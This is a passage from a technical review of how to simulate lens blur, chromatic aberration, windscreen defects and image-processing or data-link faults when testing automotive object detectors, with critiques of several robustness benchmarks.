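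A simulated rolling shutter can exaggerate the effect of a real one. *Challenges in Monocular Visual Odometry* (2017) reports large drift on simulated rolling-shutter sequences but notes that the simulated effect was relatively strong. On real rolling-shutter recordings, two of the methods tracked the selected segments to the end, and the researchers suspected causes other than rolling shutter for the failures they saw. Testers can avoid this by basing the simulation on the camera's measured row time and recorded vehicle motion.

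## Lens blur and chromatic aberration

A lens blurs every frame, even when the car is stopped and there is no motion blur. The blur varies between cameras of the same model because mass-produced lenses have small errors, and it changes further with heat and age. The point spread function (PSF), the lens's image of a single point of light, fully describes the blur for one colour at one place in the frame. Engineers also describe the same optics with the modulation transfer function, which measures sharpness, and the wavefront error, which accounts for the shape of the blur.

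### Modulation transfer function

The modulation transfer function (MTF) gives the share of contrast that survives at each level of detail. Stripes that repeat every 4 pixels have a frequency of 0.25 cycles per pixel. If they keep 60% of their contrast, the MTF at that frequency is 0.6. The finest pattern a sensor can record has one light and one dark pixel per cycle, a frequency of 0.5, known as the Nyquist frequency. A program computes the MTF from the PSF:

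MTF(*f*) = |F{PSF}(*f*)| / |F{PSF}(0)|

Here F is the Fourier transform, which separates an image into its frequencies. Engineers often summarize the curve by its MTF50, the frequency at which contrast falls to half. The MTF50 is 0.187/σ for a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of σ pixels and about 0.35/*R* for a uniform disk with a radius of *R* pixels.

The vertical bars in the formula discard the phase, which carries the asymmetry of the PSF. A PSF with a tail to the left therefore has the same MTF as its mirror image. The lens maker Schneider-Kreuznach warns in *know the optical aberrations* that an MTF plot combines the effects of all aberrations, so users can't tell from it which ones are present.

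### Wavefront error and Zernike terms

A perfect lens turns the light from a distant point into a spherical wave that converges on one spot of the sensor. In a real lens, parts of this wave run ahead or lag behind. The wavefront error *W* is the difference in path length between the real wave and the spherical one at each point of the exit pupil, the opening through which light leaves the lens. Opticians write it as a sum of standard shapes called Zernike polynomials, each multiplied by a coefficient. In the table, *ρ* is the distance from the centre of the pupil (1 at its rim) and *φ* is the angle around it.

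| Aberration | Zernike shape | Typical PSF |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus | 2*ρ*² − 1 | A disk |
| Astigmatism | *ρ*² cos 2*φ* | A line or cross, because two perpendicular directions focus at different distances |
| Coma | (3*ρ*³ − 2*ρ*) cos *φ* | A comet with a tail on one side |
| Trefoil | *ρ*³ cos 3*φ* | A star with three points |

Replacing the cosine with a sine rotates the shape. Astigmatism, for example, has one version aligned with the image axes and an oblique version at 45 degrees.

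Small wavefront errors can spread a point of light over several pixels. In an f/1.8 lens, a defocus coefficient of one wavelength of green light (0.55 micrometres) is equivalent to a sensor about 29 micrometres out of position. It blurs each point into a disk with a radius of about 8 micrometres, or 2.6 pixels on a sensor with 3-micrometre pixels.

### From wavefront to blurred image

A program can simulate lens blur in these steps:

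1. Obtain *W* for each colour, either by choosing Zernike coefficients or by tracing rays through a lens design.
2. Build the pupil function *P* · exp(2π*iW*/*λ*), where *P* is 1 inside the aperture and 0 outside, and *λ* is the wavelength.
3. Take its Fourier transform and square the magnitude, which gives the PSF.
4. Resample the PSF to the sensor's pixel size and scale it to a sum of 1, so that the blur doesn't change the brightness.
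5. Convolve each colour channel with its own PSF, in linear light.
6. Add sensor noise and run the ISP.

A single point spread function (PSF) can't describe the blur across a whole frame, because light for the edge of the image crosses the lens at an angle and meets the glass surfaces asymmetrically. In the standard approximation, coma grows in proportion to the distance from the image centre, and astigmatism grows with the square of that distance. The direction of the blur also rotates around the centre, so a pedestrian at the left edge and one at the top of the frame are blurred in different directions, even at the same distance from the centre.

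The PSF can also vary with the distance to the object. Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023), in *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations*, ignore this variation beyond the hyperfocal distance, past which everything looks about equally sharp. They put this distance at several metres for automotive lenses. It is roughly *f*²/(*Nc*), where *f* is the focal length, *N* the f-number and *c* the largest acceptable blur. At f/1.8 with an acceptable blur of 6 micrometres, it is 3.3 metres for a 6 mm lens and about 24 metres for a 16 mm lens, so a simulation of a long-range camera should include depth.

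Jakab, Barthel and colleagues (2025), in *SOLAS*, built a pipeline with a PSF that varies across the frame. They used KrakenOS, an open-source ray tracer, to model a doublet, a simple lens made of two kinds of glass. They computed a grid of PSFs for each of red, green and blue light, then convolved each PSF with the matching part of a rendered 1280 × 960-pixel fisheye image. A grid of 32 × 24 PSFs gave smoother transitions than one of 8 × 6. With the simulated lens, MTF50 was unchanged at the image centre but fell by 0.057 cycles per pixel halfway out and by 0.086 near the edge, from starting values of roughly 0.2.

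They checked the ray tracer against Zemax OpticStudio, a widely used commercial lens-design program. The root-mean-square difference between the two programs' PSFs was about 0.02 for most colours and angles, and 0.042 for blue light at the centre. If the PSFs have a peak value of 1 and the average covers the full window of 160 × 160 pixels, errors within the PSF itself could be larger. For example, a PSF that fills 1% of the window could be wrong by 0.2 throughout and still give a difference of 0.02. The check also did not include a comparison with a real lens.

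Jakab and colleagues acknowledge that the images aren't realistic. They traced the doublet only within 2 degrees of its axis but applied its PSFs to the very wide view of a fisheye camera. They did not run a detector on the images. The pipeline could work with a proper fisheye design, provided the same lens model also supplies the geometric distortion.

### Lateral and longitudinal chromatic aberration

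Glass bends each colour by a slightly different amount, which causes two defects. One of them, lateral chromatic aberration, is a difference in magnification between colours. If red is magnified 0.1% more than green, the red image of a point 960 pixels from the centre lands about 1 pixel further out. At 480 pixels the shift is about half a pixel, and at the centre it is zero. Coloured fringes therefore appear along edges and get wider towards the corners of the image.

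Longitudinal chromatic aberration is a difference in focus between colours. If green is sharp on the sensor, red and blue may focus slightly in front of it or behind it. Red and blue then blur without moving, and a coloured halo can appear even at the centre of the image. A program simulates this by giving each colour a PSF of a different width.

Many simulations replace this optical model with simple operations on the colour channels. *Sensor Transfer* (Carlson, Skinner and colleagues, 2018), a method for making rendered driving images look like real ones, shifts each channel sideways or vertically to model "lateral" chromatic aberration and scales the green channel to model the "longitudinal" kind. Neither label fits the definitions above. A shift moves a colour by the same amount everywhere, including the centre, where lateral aberration should vanish. Scaling a channel changes its magnification,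 which is lateral aberration. The pipeline has no longitudinal aberration because it blurs all three colours equally.

The operations are still useful if they are labelled correctly. Scaling two of the three colour channels by different factors is a good model of lateral chromatic aberration in a simple lens. Adding a shift moves the point where the colours coincide away from the image centre, as a tilted or off-centre lens element might. A uniform shift alone can also approximate the aberration fairly well in a small crop from the edge of a large image.

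Shifting a colour channel by half a pixel with linear interpolation makes it blurrier than the others, because interpolation averages neighbouring pixels. At 0.25 cycles per pixel, the channel's contrast falls to 71% of its original value. The blur varies across the frame because half-pixel shifts blur the channel most and whole-pixel shifts don't blur it at all. Scaling the channel in a higher-resolution render before reducing it to the sensor's resolution largely avoids this. The shift also belongs before the colour filters, since demosaicing relies on edges in different colours lining up.

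Carlson and colleagues trained a network to choose the strength of each effect so that rendered images matched the style of two real driving datasets. The chosen width of the Gaussian blur fell towards zero for both datasets. They take this as a sign that Gaussian blur doesn't resemble real blur, but the rendered images may also have already been almost as soft as real ones.

### OpticsBench and the disk blur of common benchmarks

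The defocus corruption in ImageNet-C convolves all three colour channels with the same uniform disk. For OpticsBench, Müller and colleagues replaced the disk with PSFs computed from single Zernike terms. They paired the terms into four corruptions: astigmatism, coma, trefoil, and defocus with spherical aberration (in which light through the rim of the lens focuses at a different distance from light through its centre). Each corruption has five severity levels. To keep the comparison fair, they adjusted the coefficients until each PSF matched the disk of the same severity as closely as possible in MTF50 and several measures of image similarity.

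The table gives the accuracy of one of their classifiers, DenseNet161, on a 100-class version of ImageNet. It scored 79.2% on the original images. The last column is for a second copy of the network whose training also included the aberration PSFs.

| Blur | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 3, trained on aberrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | 55.5% | 32.0% | 14.5% | 50.4% |
| Astigmatism | 50.3% | 26.8% | 12.3% | 57.0% |
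| Coma | 54.3% | 29.5% | 20.6% | 57.8% |
| Defocus and spherical | 49.9% | 27.0% | 13.2% | 56.7% |
| Trefoil | 57.3% | 30.1% | 20.9% | 59.7% |

At level 3, the disk was the mildest of the five, although its size matched theirs. At level 5, coma and trefoil were clearly milder than the disk. The disk benefited least from the extra training, presumably because the training PSFs did not include it.

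*Examining the Impact of Optical Aberrations to Image Classification and Object Detection* (Müller, Braun and Keuper, 2025) extended the benchmark to newer classifiers and to object detectors. Classification accuracy, averaged over all corruptions and levels, fell from 76.6% to 42.7%. Mean mAP fell from 0.468 to 0.257 for eight detectors trained on ordinary COCO photographs.

| Detector | mAP, original images | mAP, OpticsBench |
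|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.374 | 0.166 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 0.404 | 0.181 |
| RetinaNet with EfficientNet-B3 | 0.405 | 0.237 |
| Deformable DETR | 0.470 | 0.220 |
| YOLOX | 0.506 | 0.309 |
| DINO with Swin-L | 0.584 | 0.374 |

Detectors that scored well on sharp images did not always score well on blurred ones. RetinaNet and Cascade R-CNN scored the same on the original images, but RetinaNet scored much higher under blur. It also overtook Deformable DETR, which had scored 0.065 higher on the originals. On average, the score lost to wrong class labels roughly doubled, while the score lost to badly placed boxes fell slightly. Blur therefore interfered more with identifying objects than with placing boxes around the ones detected.

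To test whether the disk can stand in for other aberrations, the team ranked the classifiers under each type of blur at level 4 and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. When networks specially trained for robustness were left out, τ between the disk and the other corruptions was 0.36 for defocus with spherical aberration, 0.34 for astigmatism, 0.29 for trefoil and 0.06 for coma. This means that two randomly chosen models keep the same order about 67% of the time when the disk is replaced by astigmatism, and 53% of the time when it is replaced by coma, compared with 50% by chance. Some of these changes are probably swaps between models with almost equal scores, but a tester choosing a network for a lens with strong coma shouldn't rely on a disk-blur ranking.

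The absolute losses are less useful for predicting how a car camera will perform. In ImageNet-C's published code, the disk radius grows from 3 pixels at level 1 to 10 at level 5, which lowers the MTF50 from 0.12 to 0.035. Edges in real KITTI images have an MTF50 of about 0.2, so even level 1 is much blurrier than a normal driving camera. Müller and colleagues (2023) themselves described the stronger levels as an upper bound for blur across a whole image. The benchmark also applies one PSF to each finished image, after the tone curve, and adds no sensor noise.

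A second dataset in the 2025 paper, LensCorruptions, uses PSFs from real lens designs. The team traced rays through 718 published photographic lenses and selected 100 that covered the whole range of sharpness. For each lens, they computed PSFs at five distances from the image centre and for three wavelengths. They treated each COCO or ImageNet picture as a small crop from a larger sensor, so one PSF per picture was a reasonable approximation. The performance of pretrained models also varied significantly across these lenses. The blurs are more varied than those from single Zernike terms, but they come from photographic lenses modelled without manufacturing errors, and the team had to assume the pixel size.

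### Blur that hardly affected detection

Jakab, Braun and colleagues (2024) reached almost the opposite result in *SS-SFR*. They applied Gaussian blur to 2,126 images from Virtual KITTI, a rendered copy of KITTI driving scenes, and measured MTF50 on edges in the images. The calculated values in the table assume that the original edges already had a slight Gaussian blur.

| Blur σ (pixels) | MTF50, measured | MTF50, calculated | Faster R-CNN mAP | YOLOF mAP | DETR mAP |
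|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.695 | 0.601 | 0.619 |
| 1 | 0.160 | 0.149 | 0.691 | 0.598 | 0.623 |
| 2 | 0.120 | 0.088 | 0.691 | 0.597 | 0.612 |
| 3 | 0.119 | 0.061 | 0.692 | 0.592 | 0.611 |

Although measured sharpness halved, each detector's best and worst scores differed by less than 2%. Jakab and colleagues suggest that an out-of-focus camera may not significantly impair object detection.

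The measured MTF50 barely changed between σ = 2 and σ = 3, but it should have fallen by almost a third. The edge-finding program may have skipped the softest edges or cut out regions too narrow to contain them. By calculation, the strongest blur is as severe as a disk with a radius of about 5.6 pixels, between levels 2 and 3 of ImageNet-C, so the blur wasn't unusually weak.

Training is the most likely explanation for the difference. Jakab and colleagues trained a new copy of each detector for every blur level and tested it on images with the same blur. The detectors in OpticsBench had no special training for blur. In the OpticsBench classification tests, training on aberrations almost doubled DenseNet161's accuracy at level 3, and Sayed and Brostow found a similarly large benefit with motion blur. OpticsBench therefore estimates what happens when an existing system's lens becomes blurrier,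 while *SS-SFR* estimates how well a system designed for a blurry lens could work.

Two features of *SS-SFR* probably made the task easier still. Its images contain no simulated sensor noise. At σ = 3, a pattern that repeats every 10 pixels keeps 17% of its contrast, so a difference of 100 grey levels becomes 17. A network can still use that difference in a clean image, but noise might hide it. The images also come from Virtual KITTI's video sequences, so if *SS-SFR* split the frames at random, many test images were almost identical to training images. Faster R-CNN's score for small objects rose from 0.513 without blur to 0.561 at the strongest blur, which suggests that the test set of about 200 images was too small to measure small-object scores reliably.

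### Detection through a modelled lens and windscreen

The most detailed recent detection test of a particular automotive camera comes from General Motors. In *On the Relation between Optical Aperture and Automotive Object Detection*, Bar-Shalom, Philipp and Kishon (2025) modelled a 16 mm lens behind the windscreen of a Cadillac Escalade. They used Zemax to compute point spread functions (PSFs) for three colours at 19 distances from 10 to 100 metres, with a separate PSF for each block of 51 × 51 pixels. They used depth maps to select the PSFs for each part of 41,000 rendered images. After blurring the images, they added noise measured on a real camera, following the order in which blur and noise arise in a camera.

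One study compared a round aperture at f/1.8, a plus-shaped one at f/2.4, and a horizontal and a vertical slit at f/3.4. For each aperture and each of four noise levels, the researchers trained five small YOLOv8 networks to detect traffic signs and lights, for a total of 80 networks. The plus-shaped aperture had a higher MTF than the round one everywhere in the frame, but it did not improve detection. None of the 48 comparisons between apertures that the paper lists for tiny and small objects showed a statistically significant difference. The strongest noise lowered detection scores with every aperture.

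Bar-Shalom and colleagues conclude that cheaper lenses with smaller apertures might be good enough. But as in *SS-SFR*, each network was trained and tested on the same blur. With only five scores per setting, the comparison could also have missed modest differences. The slits admit 28% as much light as the round aperture, so they need about 11 dB more gain for an equally bright image. The tests compare all apertures at the same nominal gain. If that setting excludes the extra gain, the tests favour the smaller apertures in the dark.

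### Windscreen quality

Suppliers test a windscreen's optical quality before it is fitted to a car, mainly by measuring its refractive power, which is how strongly the glass focuses light. Wolf, Ulrich and Braun (2023) argue in *Windscreen Optical Quality for AI Algorithms* that neither refractive power nor the modulation transfer function (MTF) is sufficient for approving windscreens for cameras whose images go to neural networks.

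A windscreen's refractive power along a direction *x* is the second derivative of the wavefront error, ∂²*W*/∂*x*². The industry specifies it only for the horizontal and vertical directions. Oblique astigmatism has a wavefront error proportional to *xy*, whose second derivative is zero in both of these directions, so a windscreen with this aberration alone would blur the image diagonally and still have a measured refractive power of zero. A further measurement at 45 degrees would reveal the astigmatism.

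The case against testing a windscreen's MTF alone is that it can't simply be multiplied by the camera's MTF to give that of the whole system. That works only if their effects are independent. Wolf and colleagues measured a camera with and without a windscreen, and found that adding the windscreen lowered the MTF value from 52% to 39% in one direction but raised it from about 46% to 53% in the other. Multiplication could not produce that increase, because no MTF exceeds 1. The windscreen had partly corrected a focus error in the lens, as glasses do for an eye. Testing windscreens alone may therefore pass one that fails with a particular camera, or reject one that might have worked well.

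A single camera and windscreen are enough to disprove the multiplication rule, but not to establish how often such combinations occur in production. The paper also doesn't test a detector. Wolf, Ulrich and Kapoor (2023) supply part of the missing evidence in *Sensitivity analysis of AI-based algorithms for autonomous driving on optical wavefront aberrations*. They simulated many windscreens with random amounts of defocus and both kinds of astigmatism, up to one wavelength each. They applied the resulting blur to KITTI images, which had no windscreen blur because the camera was mounted on the roof, and measured the mean IoU of the segmentation network HRNet.

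The Strehl ratio predicted the network's score better than refractive power or the MTF at half the Nyquist frequency, neither of which was reliable. The ratio is the area under the MTF curve divided by the area for a perfect lens, so it accounts for all frequencies. A second measure, based on the squared MTF, also worked well. The results were similar for a network that performs several driving tasks, including vehicle and traffic-sign detection. Defocus did more harm than astigmatism, and HRNet became increasingly overconfident as the blur grew.

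One plausible reason a single MTF value is a weak measure is that it can rise as blur increases. A blur disk with a radius of 2.4 pixels removes all contrast from stripes at half the Nyquist frequency, but a disk with a radius of 3.3 pixels leaves 13% of their contrast, with light and dark reversed.

The simulation includes no coma or trefoil and models only telephoto lenses, although the team checked its predicted MTF against measurements of a real windscreen. It also combines each windscreen with a perfect lens. A real lens may cancel or worsen the windscreen's aberrations, so the Strehl ratio of a windscreen alone has the same problem as its MTF.

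Wavefront errors, unlike MTFs, can be added. If a supplier measured the wavefront error of a windscreen, a program could add it to that of any camera and compute the PSF of the pair. According to Wolf, Ulrich and Braun, the equipment for this measurement is too slow and expensive for testing every windscreen. They propose using it in the laboratory to build simulations that identify the aberrations a network can't tolerate. A faster production test would then be designed for those aberrations.

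## Image processing and data transfer faults

A wrong ISP setting or a bad cable after the ISP can spoil the picture even when the sensor captures a perfect raw image. ISP faults are often easier to simulate than lens or sensor defects because each ISP step is a calculation. A tester with raw images and a software ISP can reproduce many of these faults exactly by changing or removing one step. The examples below use the display curve *y* = *x*^(1/2.2) and eight-bit output. With these settings, a mid-grey surface at 18% of full scale has a value of 117 in all three colours.

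### Black level, demosaicing and denoising

The ISP begins by subtracting the black level, the value that stands for no light. If it subtracts too little, an offset remains in every pixel. In the green channel, an offset of 1% of full scale changes black from 0 to 31 but mid-grey only from 117 to 120. White balance then multiplies the offset along with the signal. With gains of 2 for red and 1.5 for blue, black becomes (43, 31, 38), which gives the shadows a purplish haze. Subtracting too much sets the darkest values to zero, so a person in dark clothes can merge with an unlit wall. To simulate either fault, a program adds a positive or negative constant to the raw values before white balance, then clips at zero.

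Most ISPs also brighten the corners of the raw image to compensate for vignetting. Without this step, the corners stay dark. If the ISP applies it twice, the corners become too bright. A tester can imitate this double correction by squaring the correction factors.

Demosaicing depends on the layout of the colour filters. If the ISP uses a layout that is off by one column, it takes red and blue from the green pixels, and green from the red and blue ones. A green traffic light then turns magenta, and strongly coloured surfaces show a fine mesh. If the layout is off by one row and one column, red and blue are swapped. A tester can produce either fault by cropping a column, or a row and a column, from the raw image without changing the ISP's layout setting. If the ISP skips demosaicing, the output has one value per pixel and looks like a grey image with a checkered texture.

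A common denoiser, the bilateral filter, gives each neighbouring pixel in its average the weight

*w* = exp(−*d*² / 2*s*²) · exp(−Δ² / 2*r*²)

where *d* is its distance, Δ its difference in brightness, and *s* and *r* are settings. The second factor protects edges. With *r* at 10 grey levels, it is 0.0003 for a neighbour 40 levels darker, so the filter hardly mixes a pedestrian with a road 40 levels brighter. With *r* at 70, the factor is 0.85 and the outline blurs. Simulating excessive denoising only takes a larger *r*. To simulate missing denoising, the tester switches the step off, but the raw image needs realistic noise for this to have the right effect.

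### White balance, colour correction and tone

Suppose the correct white balance gains are 2 for red and 1.5 for blue in daylight, and 1.2 and 2.8 under an incandescent lamp. If the camera keeps the daylight gains under the lamp, a mid-grey wall comes out as (148, 117, 88), a light brown. The simulation applies the wrong gains to the raw channels, before colour correction and the tone curve.

The colour-correction matrix compensates for the overlap between the sensor's colour filters. For example, one row may compute red as 1.6 times the measured red, minus 0.5 times the green, minus 0.1 times the blue. The coefficients in each row add up to 1, so greys stay the same. Without the matrix, colours look dull and a red brake light is harder to tell from an orange one. The image also has less noise, because the matrix amplifies it, by a factor of 1.68 for independent noise in the example row.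 To simulate a missing or incorrect matrix, a tester can replace it with the identity matrix or another camera's matrix.

Without the tone curve, mid-grey has a value of 46 instead of 117 and the image looks dark. If two programs each apply the curve, mid-grey rises to 179 and the image looks washed out. If the ISP rounds to eight bits before applying the curve, the four darkest output values are 0, 21, 28 and 34, so smooth shadows break into visible steps. Local tone mapping can amplify noise in a plain sky if its contrast limit is too high.

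### Sharpening and compression

Sharpening usually subtracts a blurred copy of the image from the original, multiplies the difference by a gain, and adds the result back to the original. At an edge between values of 100 and 150, averaging three pixels gives 117 on the dark side and 133 on the bright side. With a gain of 3, the pixels beside the edge become 50 and 200, which people see as a halo. The same filter amplifies noise that is independent between pixels about 3.3 times. To simulate the fault, a tester applies sharpening after the tone curve, as many ISPs do, and varies the gain.

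JPEG compression describes each 8 × 8 pixel block as a sum of wave patterns, then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of some step size. A faint texture with a strength of 14 survives a step size of 10 but disappears at 30. Large steps leave flat blocks with visible borders. Video encoders store most frames as changes from other frames, so a tester should encode a whole sequence at the camera's bit rate instead of compressing each frame separately.

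### Faults after the ISP

A frozen frame is hard to notice because the image looks normal. At 30 frames per second, ten repeated frames last a third of a second, in which a car at 20 metres per second travels 6.7 metres. A pedestrian 75 pixels wide who crosses the image at 300 pixels per second moves 100 pixels in that time, so the detected box no longer overlaps the true position. To simulate a freeze, a program repeats an image while it keeps updating the labels. Some tests should repeat the old timestamp, which software can easily check, and others should give the old image a new one.

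In the second case, the system has to compare pixels. Noise from a real camera changes with every frame, so two identical frames are a strong sign of a freeze. This check fails in a simulator without noise, because a parked car also produces identical frames. To simulate a lost frame, the tester removes the image and lets the receiving software respond as it would in the vehicle.

On an uncompressed link, one flipped bit changes an eight-bit value by 1 to 128, depending on the bit's position. A lost packet leaves a gap, which the receiver may fill with black or with data from the previous frame. In compressed video, the damage can spread to later frames until the next one that the encoder stored in full. The most faithful way to simulate this is to damage the encoded data and run the real decoder, because random squares pasted onto finished frames don't spread to later ones.

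If the receiver misidentifies the start of each row, the image shifts sideways and wraps around. If it reads a memory buffer while the camera is still writing to it, the resulting image combines the top of one frame with the bottom of another. Software that reads the colour channels in the wrong order turns red brake lights blue but leaves greys unchanged. A program can create all three faults by rearranging pixel values.

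Banding has several causes that need different simulations. Electrical interference during readout adds stripes to the raw data. A flickering lamp makes bright and dark bands under a rolling shutter, so the simulation should model the flicker in the scene light. Rounding to too few bits creates steps in smooth areas, which the tester can reproduce in the ISP.

### Faults and tuning choices

A fault is a failed step in the image pipeline, whereas a tuning choice is a valid setting that differs from the one used for the detector's training images. To test a fault, a tester should introduce it mid-drive, measure how soon the vehicle's software flags it, and record what the vehicle does next. To test tuning, the tester should run the detector across the settings a supplier might ship and check that accuracy stays acceptable at all of them. A software update can change the tuning of a whole fleet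 overnight, while a fault may affect only one car.

The most detailed study of tuning is *Impact of ISP Tuning on Object Detection* (Molloy, Deegan and colleagues, 2023), from the universities of Galway and Limerick and the car-parts supplier Valeo. The researchers used openISP, an open-source software ISP, to process 580 raw images of cars, cyclists and pedestrians in a car park. They varied eight steps one at a time around a default that an expert had tuned for human viewers, then ran 14 detectors trained on COCO photographs. AP fell gradually as the settings moved away from the default. On average, changes to contrast lowered AP the most, followed by changes to sharpening, denoising, the tone curve, hue, saturation, local tone mapping and demosaicing.

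This order depends heavily on the ranges they chose. They varied the exponent of the tone curve from 0.1 to 2, which moves mid-grey from 215 to 8. Demosaicing came last, but they only switched between four standard methods for it. Molloy and colleagues recount that Buckler and others disabled steps completely in 2017, instead of tuning them, and found that demosaicing and the tone curve mattered most. Disabling either one reduced a detector's performance by about 10%.

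Two other features of the study limit how far its results apply to real cameras. The light was good and the camera gain was low, so denoising had little noise to remove and could do little but harm. Molloy and colleagues also imitated wrong white balance by rotating hue, which turns red into cyan at 180 degrees but leaves grey surfaces grey. A real white-balance error tints grey surfaces.

Detection of small objects worsened sooner and more severely than detection of large ones. As denoising became stronger, both detectors examined in detail missed more objects. Molloy and colleagues calculated how much AP each detector would regain if it found every missed object. This figure rose from 0.178 to 0.210 for YOLOv5m and from 0.247 to 0.397 for Faster R-CNN. The average confidence of the remaining detections also rose, probably because the detectors no longer found the difficult objects. Monitoring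 only average confidence would therefore not reveal this fault.

An ISP's default settings aren't necessarily best for a detector. In 2019, *Overview and Empirical Analysis of ISP Parameter Tuning for Visual Perception* reported that sharpening filters changed the rate of correctly detected pedestrians by between −3.2% and +14.4%, and contrast filters by up to 10% in either direction. Mosleh and others later tuned a hardware ISP directly for detection and, according to Molloy and colleagues, raised AP by 30% over manual tuning on 440 driving images. Testers can't assume that images which look worse to people will also lower a detector's score.

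Training a detector on varied ISP settings makes it only partly robust to them. Molloy and colleagues trained one Faster R-CNN on the default settings and another on several extreme ones. The network trained on extreme settings detected small objects better throughout, by more than 5 points at the strongest contrast. But as denoising increased, both networks began to fail at the same setting and declined at the same rate, presumably because the filter had removed detail that training could not restore. The training and test images came from the same car park, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

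### A library of camera failures

In *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, Ceccarelli and Secci (2020) listed 26 ways a camera's lens, body, colour filter, sensor and ISP can fail, from a scratched lens to an ISP that stops responding. They had no data on how often each failure occurs, so they could not rate the risks. Their software library simulates 15 types of failure in 130 settings. It omits failures that produce no image, which a test of the complete vehicle would have to include.

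The researchers applied the library to about 500 KITTI images and ran six detectors, two of which use a stereo pair. For those two, they altered only one camera's images. Uncorrected chromatic aberration was among the most harmful failures. The table gives AP for cars at an IoU threshold of 0.7.

| Detector | Original images | Weaker aberration | Stronger aberration with blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastBox | 0.866 | 0.230 | 0.008 |
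| SqueezeDet | 0.865 | 0.422 | 0.050 |
| SqueezeDet+ | 0.888 | 0.528 | 0.135 |
| ResNet50 | 0.879 | 0.564 | 0.069 |
| DSGN (stereo) | 0.897 | 0.584 | 0.294 |
| Disp R-CNN (stereo) | 0.899 | 0.798 | 0.376 |

The stereo detectors almost entirely lost the ability to locate objects in space, though their scores for boxes in the image fell less. With the weaker aberration, Disp R-CNN's AP for three-dimensional boxes fell from 0.579 to 0.025. A likely reason is that the aberration made it harder to match points between the two cameras. Strong blur and extreme brightness also greatly reduced performance, while banding and up to 500 dead pixels lowered AP by at most about 4 points.

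Several of the simulated ISP failures are too crude to support conclusions about real cameras. To simulate missing demosaicing, the library doubles the height and width of the image and spreads the colours over the extra pixels. DSGN crashed on these images and all four single-camera detectors scored 0, but Disp R-CNN still reached 0.895. Ceccarelli and Secci attribute the failures to the image size. A real ISP that skips demosaicing doesn't enlarge the image, so the zeros don't measure the effect of the missing step.

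To simulate a missing colour filter, the library multiplies red, green and blue by 0.299, 0.587 and 0.114, the weights for converting colour to grey. If the program doesn't add the three products, white becomes dark green (76, 150, 29). If it does, the result has only one channel, which could explain why Disp R-CNN crashed. The single-camera detectors fell below 0.10. Molloy and colleagues also removed all colour in their saturation test, but saturation ranked among the milder settings. The detectors differ, but the comparison suggests that something other than lost colour caused the drop.

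Ceccarelli and Secci simulate loss of sharpness with a function from the Python image library Pillow, in which a factor of 1 keeps the original image and 0 gives a slightly blurred copy. They went down to −5, which they describe as severe loss of sharpness. At that value, however, fine detail returns with light and dark reversed, at five times its original strength. Four of the six detectors still scored at least 0.70 on boxes in the image, but this is little evidence of their tolerance of soft images.

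The scale of the noise is also unclear. Settings run from 0.2 to 5, and the paper calls the noise at 5 excessive, but a standard deviation of 5 grey levels out of 255 would look like light grain. The code may scale the numbers differently or let negative values wrap around to bright ones.

In a second experiment, Ceccarelli and Secci tested 17 of the failures on a trained driving agent in CARLA, a driving simulator. The agent steered using one camera image of 384 × 160 pixels. It completed 150 runs with clean images and 150 with each failure, about 80 hours of simulated driving in total. It had 4 collisions with clean images, 5 with a single dead pixel and 6 with banding, differences small enough to be due to chance. Black images, blur, noise, condensation and a broken lens did the most harm.

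Most collisions happened in turns, but the agent could often still avoid a vehicle straight ahead. Some runs succeeded with a black image because the road was straight and empty. A tester should choose routes the car can't complete without its camera. The failures were present in every frame, so the experiment doesn't show how the agent would respond to a fault that begins in the middle of a turn.

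### Sixteen faults on finished photographs

A 2024 benchmark concentrates on damaged hardware and bugs in the image pipeline. Its project page, *real word corruptions*, lists five camera faults, eight ISP faults and three circuit board faults. The camera faults include fog, although fog is part of the scene. The ISP faults affect most of the steps above: black-level correction (too little or too much), lens shading correction, white balance, bad-pixel repair, demosaicing, the tone curve and colour conversion. The board faults are errors in synchronisation, memory and the data cable.

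The researchers applied each fault at five severity levels to COCO and to BDD100K, a driving-image dataset, and named the results COCO-C and BDD100K-C. They tested twelve detectors and averaged the errors over both datasets and all five levels. *Systematic evaluation results* reports that faults involving colour changes were especially harmful and that a high score on clean images didn't guarantee robustness. Transformer-based detectors missed fewer objects than the others.

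Both datasets consist of finished photographs, so a program that simulates a fault must either estimate the original black level and filter mosaic or imitate the look of the fault. Averaging over severity levels also hides whether a detector gets steadily worse or works up to some level and then fails.

In 2026, *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* applied the same sixteen faults to the 5,000 COCO validation images and ran the newer detector YOLOv10-m on them. Camera and board faults caused abrupt failures that the usual noise and blur filters don't represent well. This is plausible, since a lost band of rows either covers an object or misses it. The tests used single images, so they could not include frozen or late frames.

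An older set of images is also called COCO-C. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) applied ImageNet-C's fifteen corruptions to COCO, and scores on that set aren't comparable with scores on the sixteen faults. The paper also set a rule that testers should not train detectors on these corruptions, because the aim is to measure how detectors handle unseen defects.

### Defects inserted into raw data

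RAW-Bench, the benchmark from Cui and colleagues, adds its 17 corruptions to raw data, then processes the result with different ISPs. The table gives mAP on PASCAL RAW for a RetinaNet detector with a ResNet-18 backbone, trained and tested on images with the same defect. Lite-ISP and InvISP are neural networks that replace the usual chain of processing steps.

| Defect in the raw data | Demosaicing only | Hand-designed ISP | Lite-ISP | InvISP |
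|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.877 | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.841 |
| Low light | 0.803 | 0.819 | 0.719 | 0.709 |
| Overexposure | 0.877 | 0.856 | 0.842 | 0.866 |
| Flare | 0.840 | 0.764 | 0.801 | 0.829 |
| Rain | 0.836 | 0.787 | 0.790 | 0.839 |
| Sensor noise | 0.862 | 0.863 | 0.858 | 0.855 |

How much a defect lowered the score depended on the ISP that followed it. Low light lowered the score by 0.041 with the hand-designed ISP and by more than 0.13 with either neural network. Flare lowered it by 0.096 with the hand-designed ISP but only 0.012 with InvISP. The same pattern appeared with a larger ResNet-50 backbone. A filter on a finished photograph can't reveal this interaction because the ISP has already run. Smaller differences are less reliable. For example, InvISP scored higher on overexposed images than on clean ones, probably because of chance in training.

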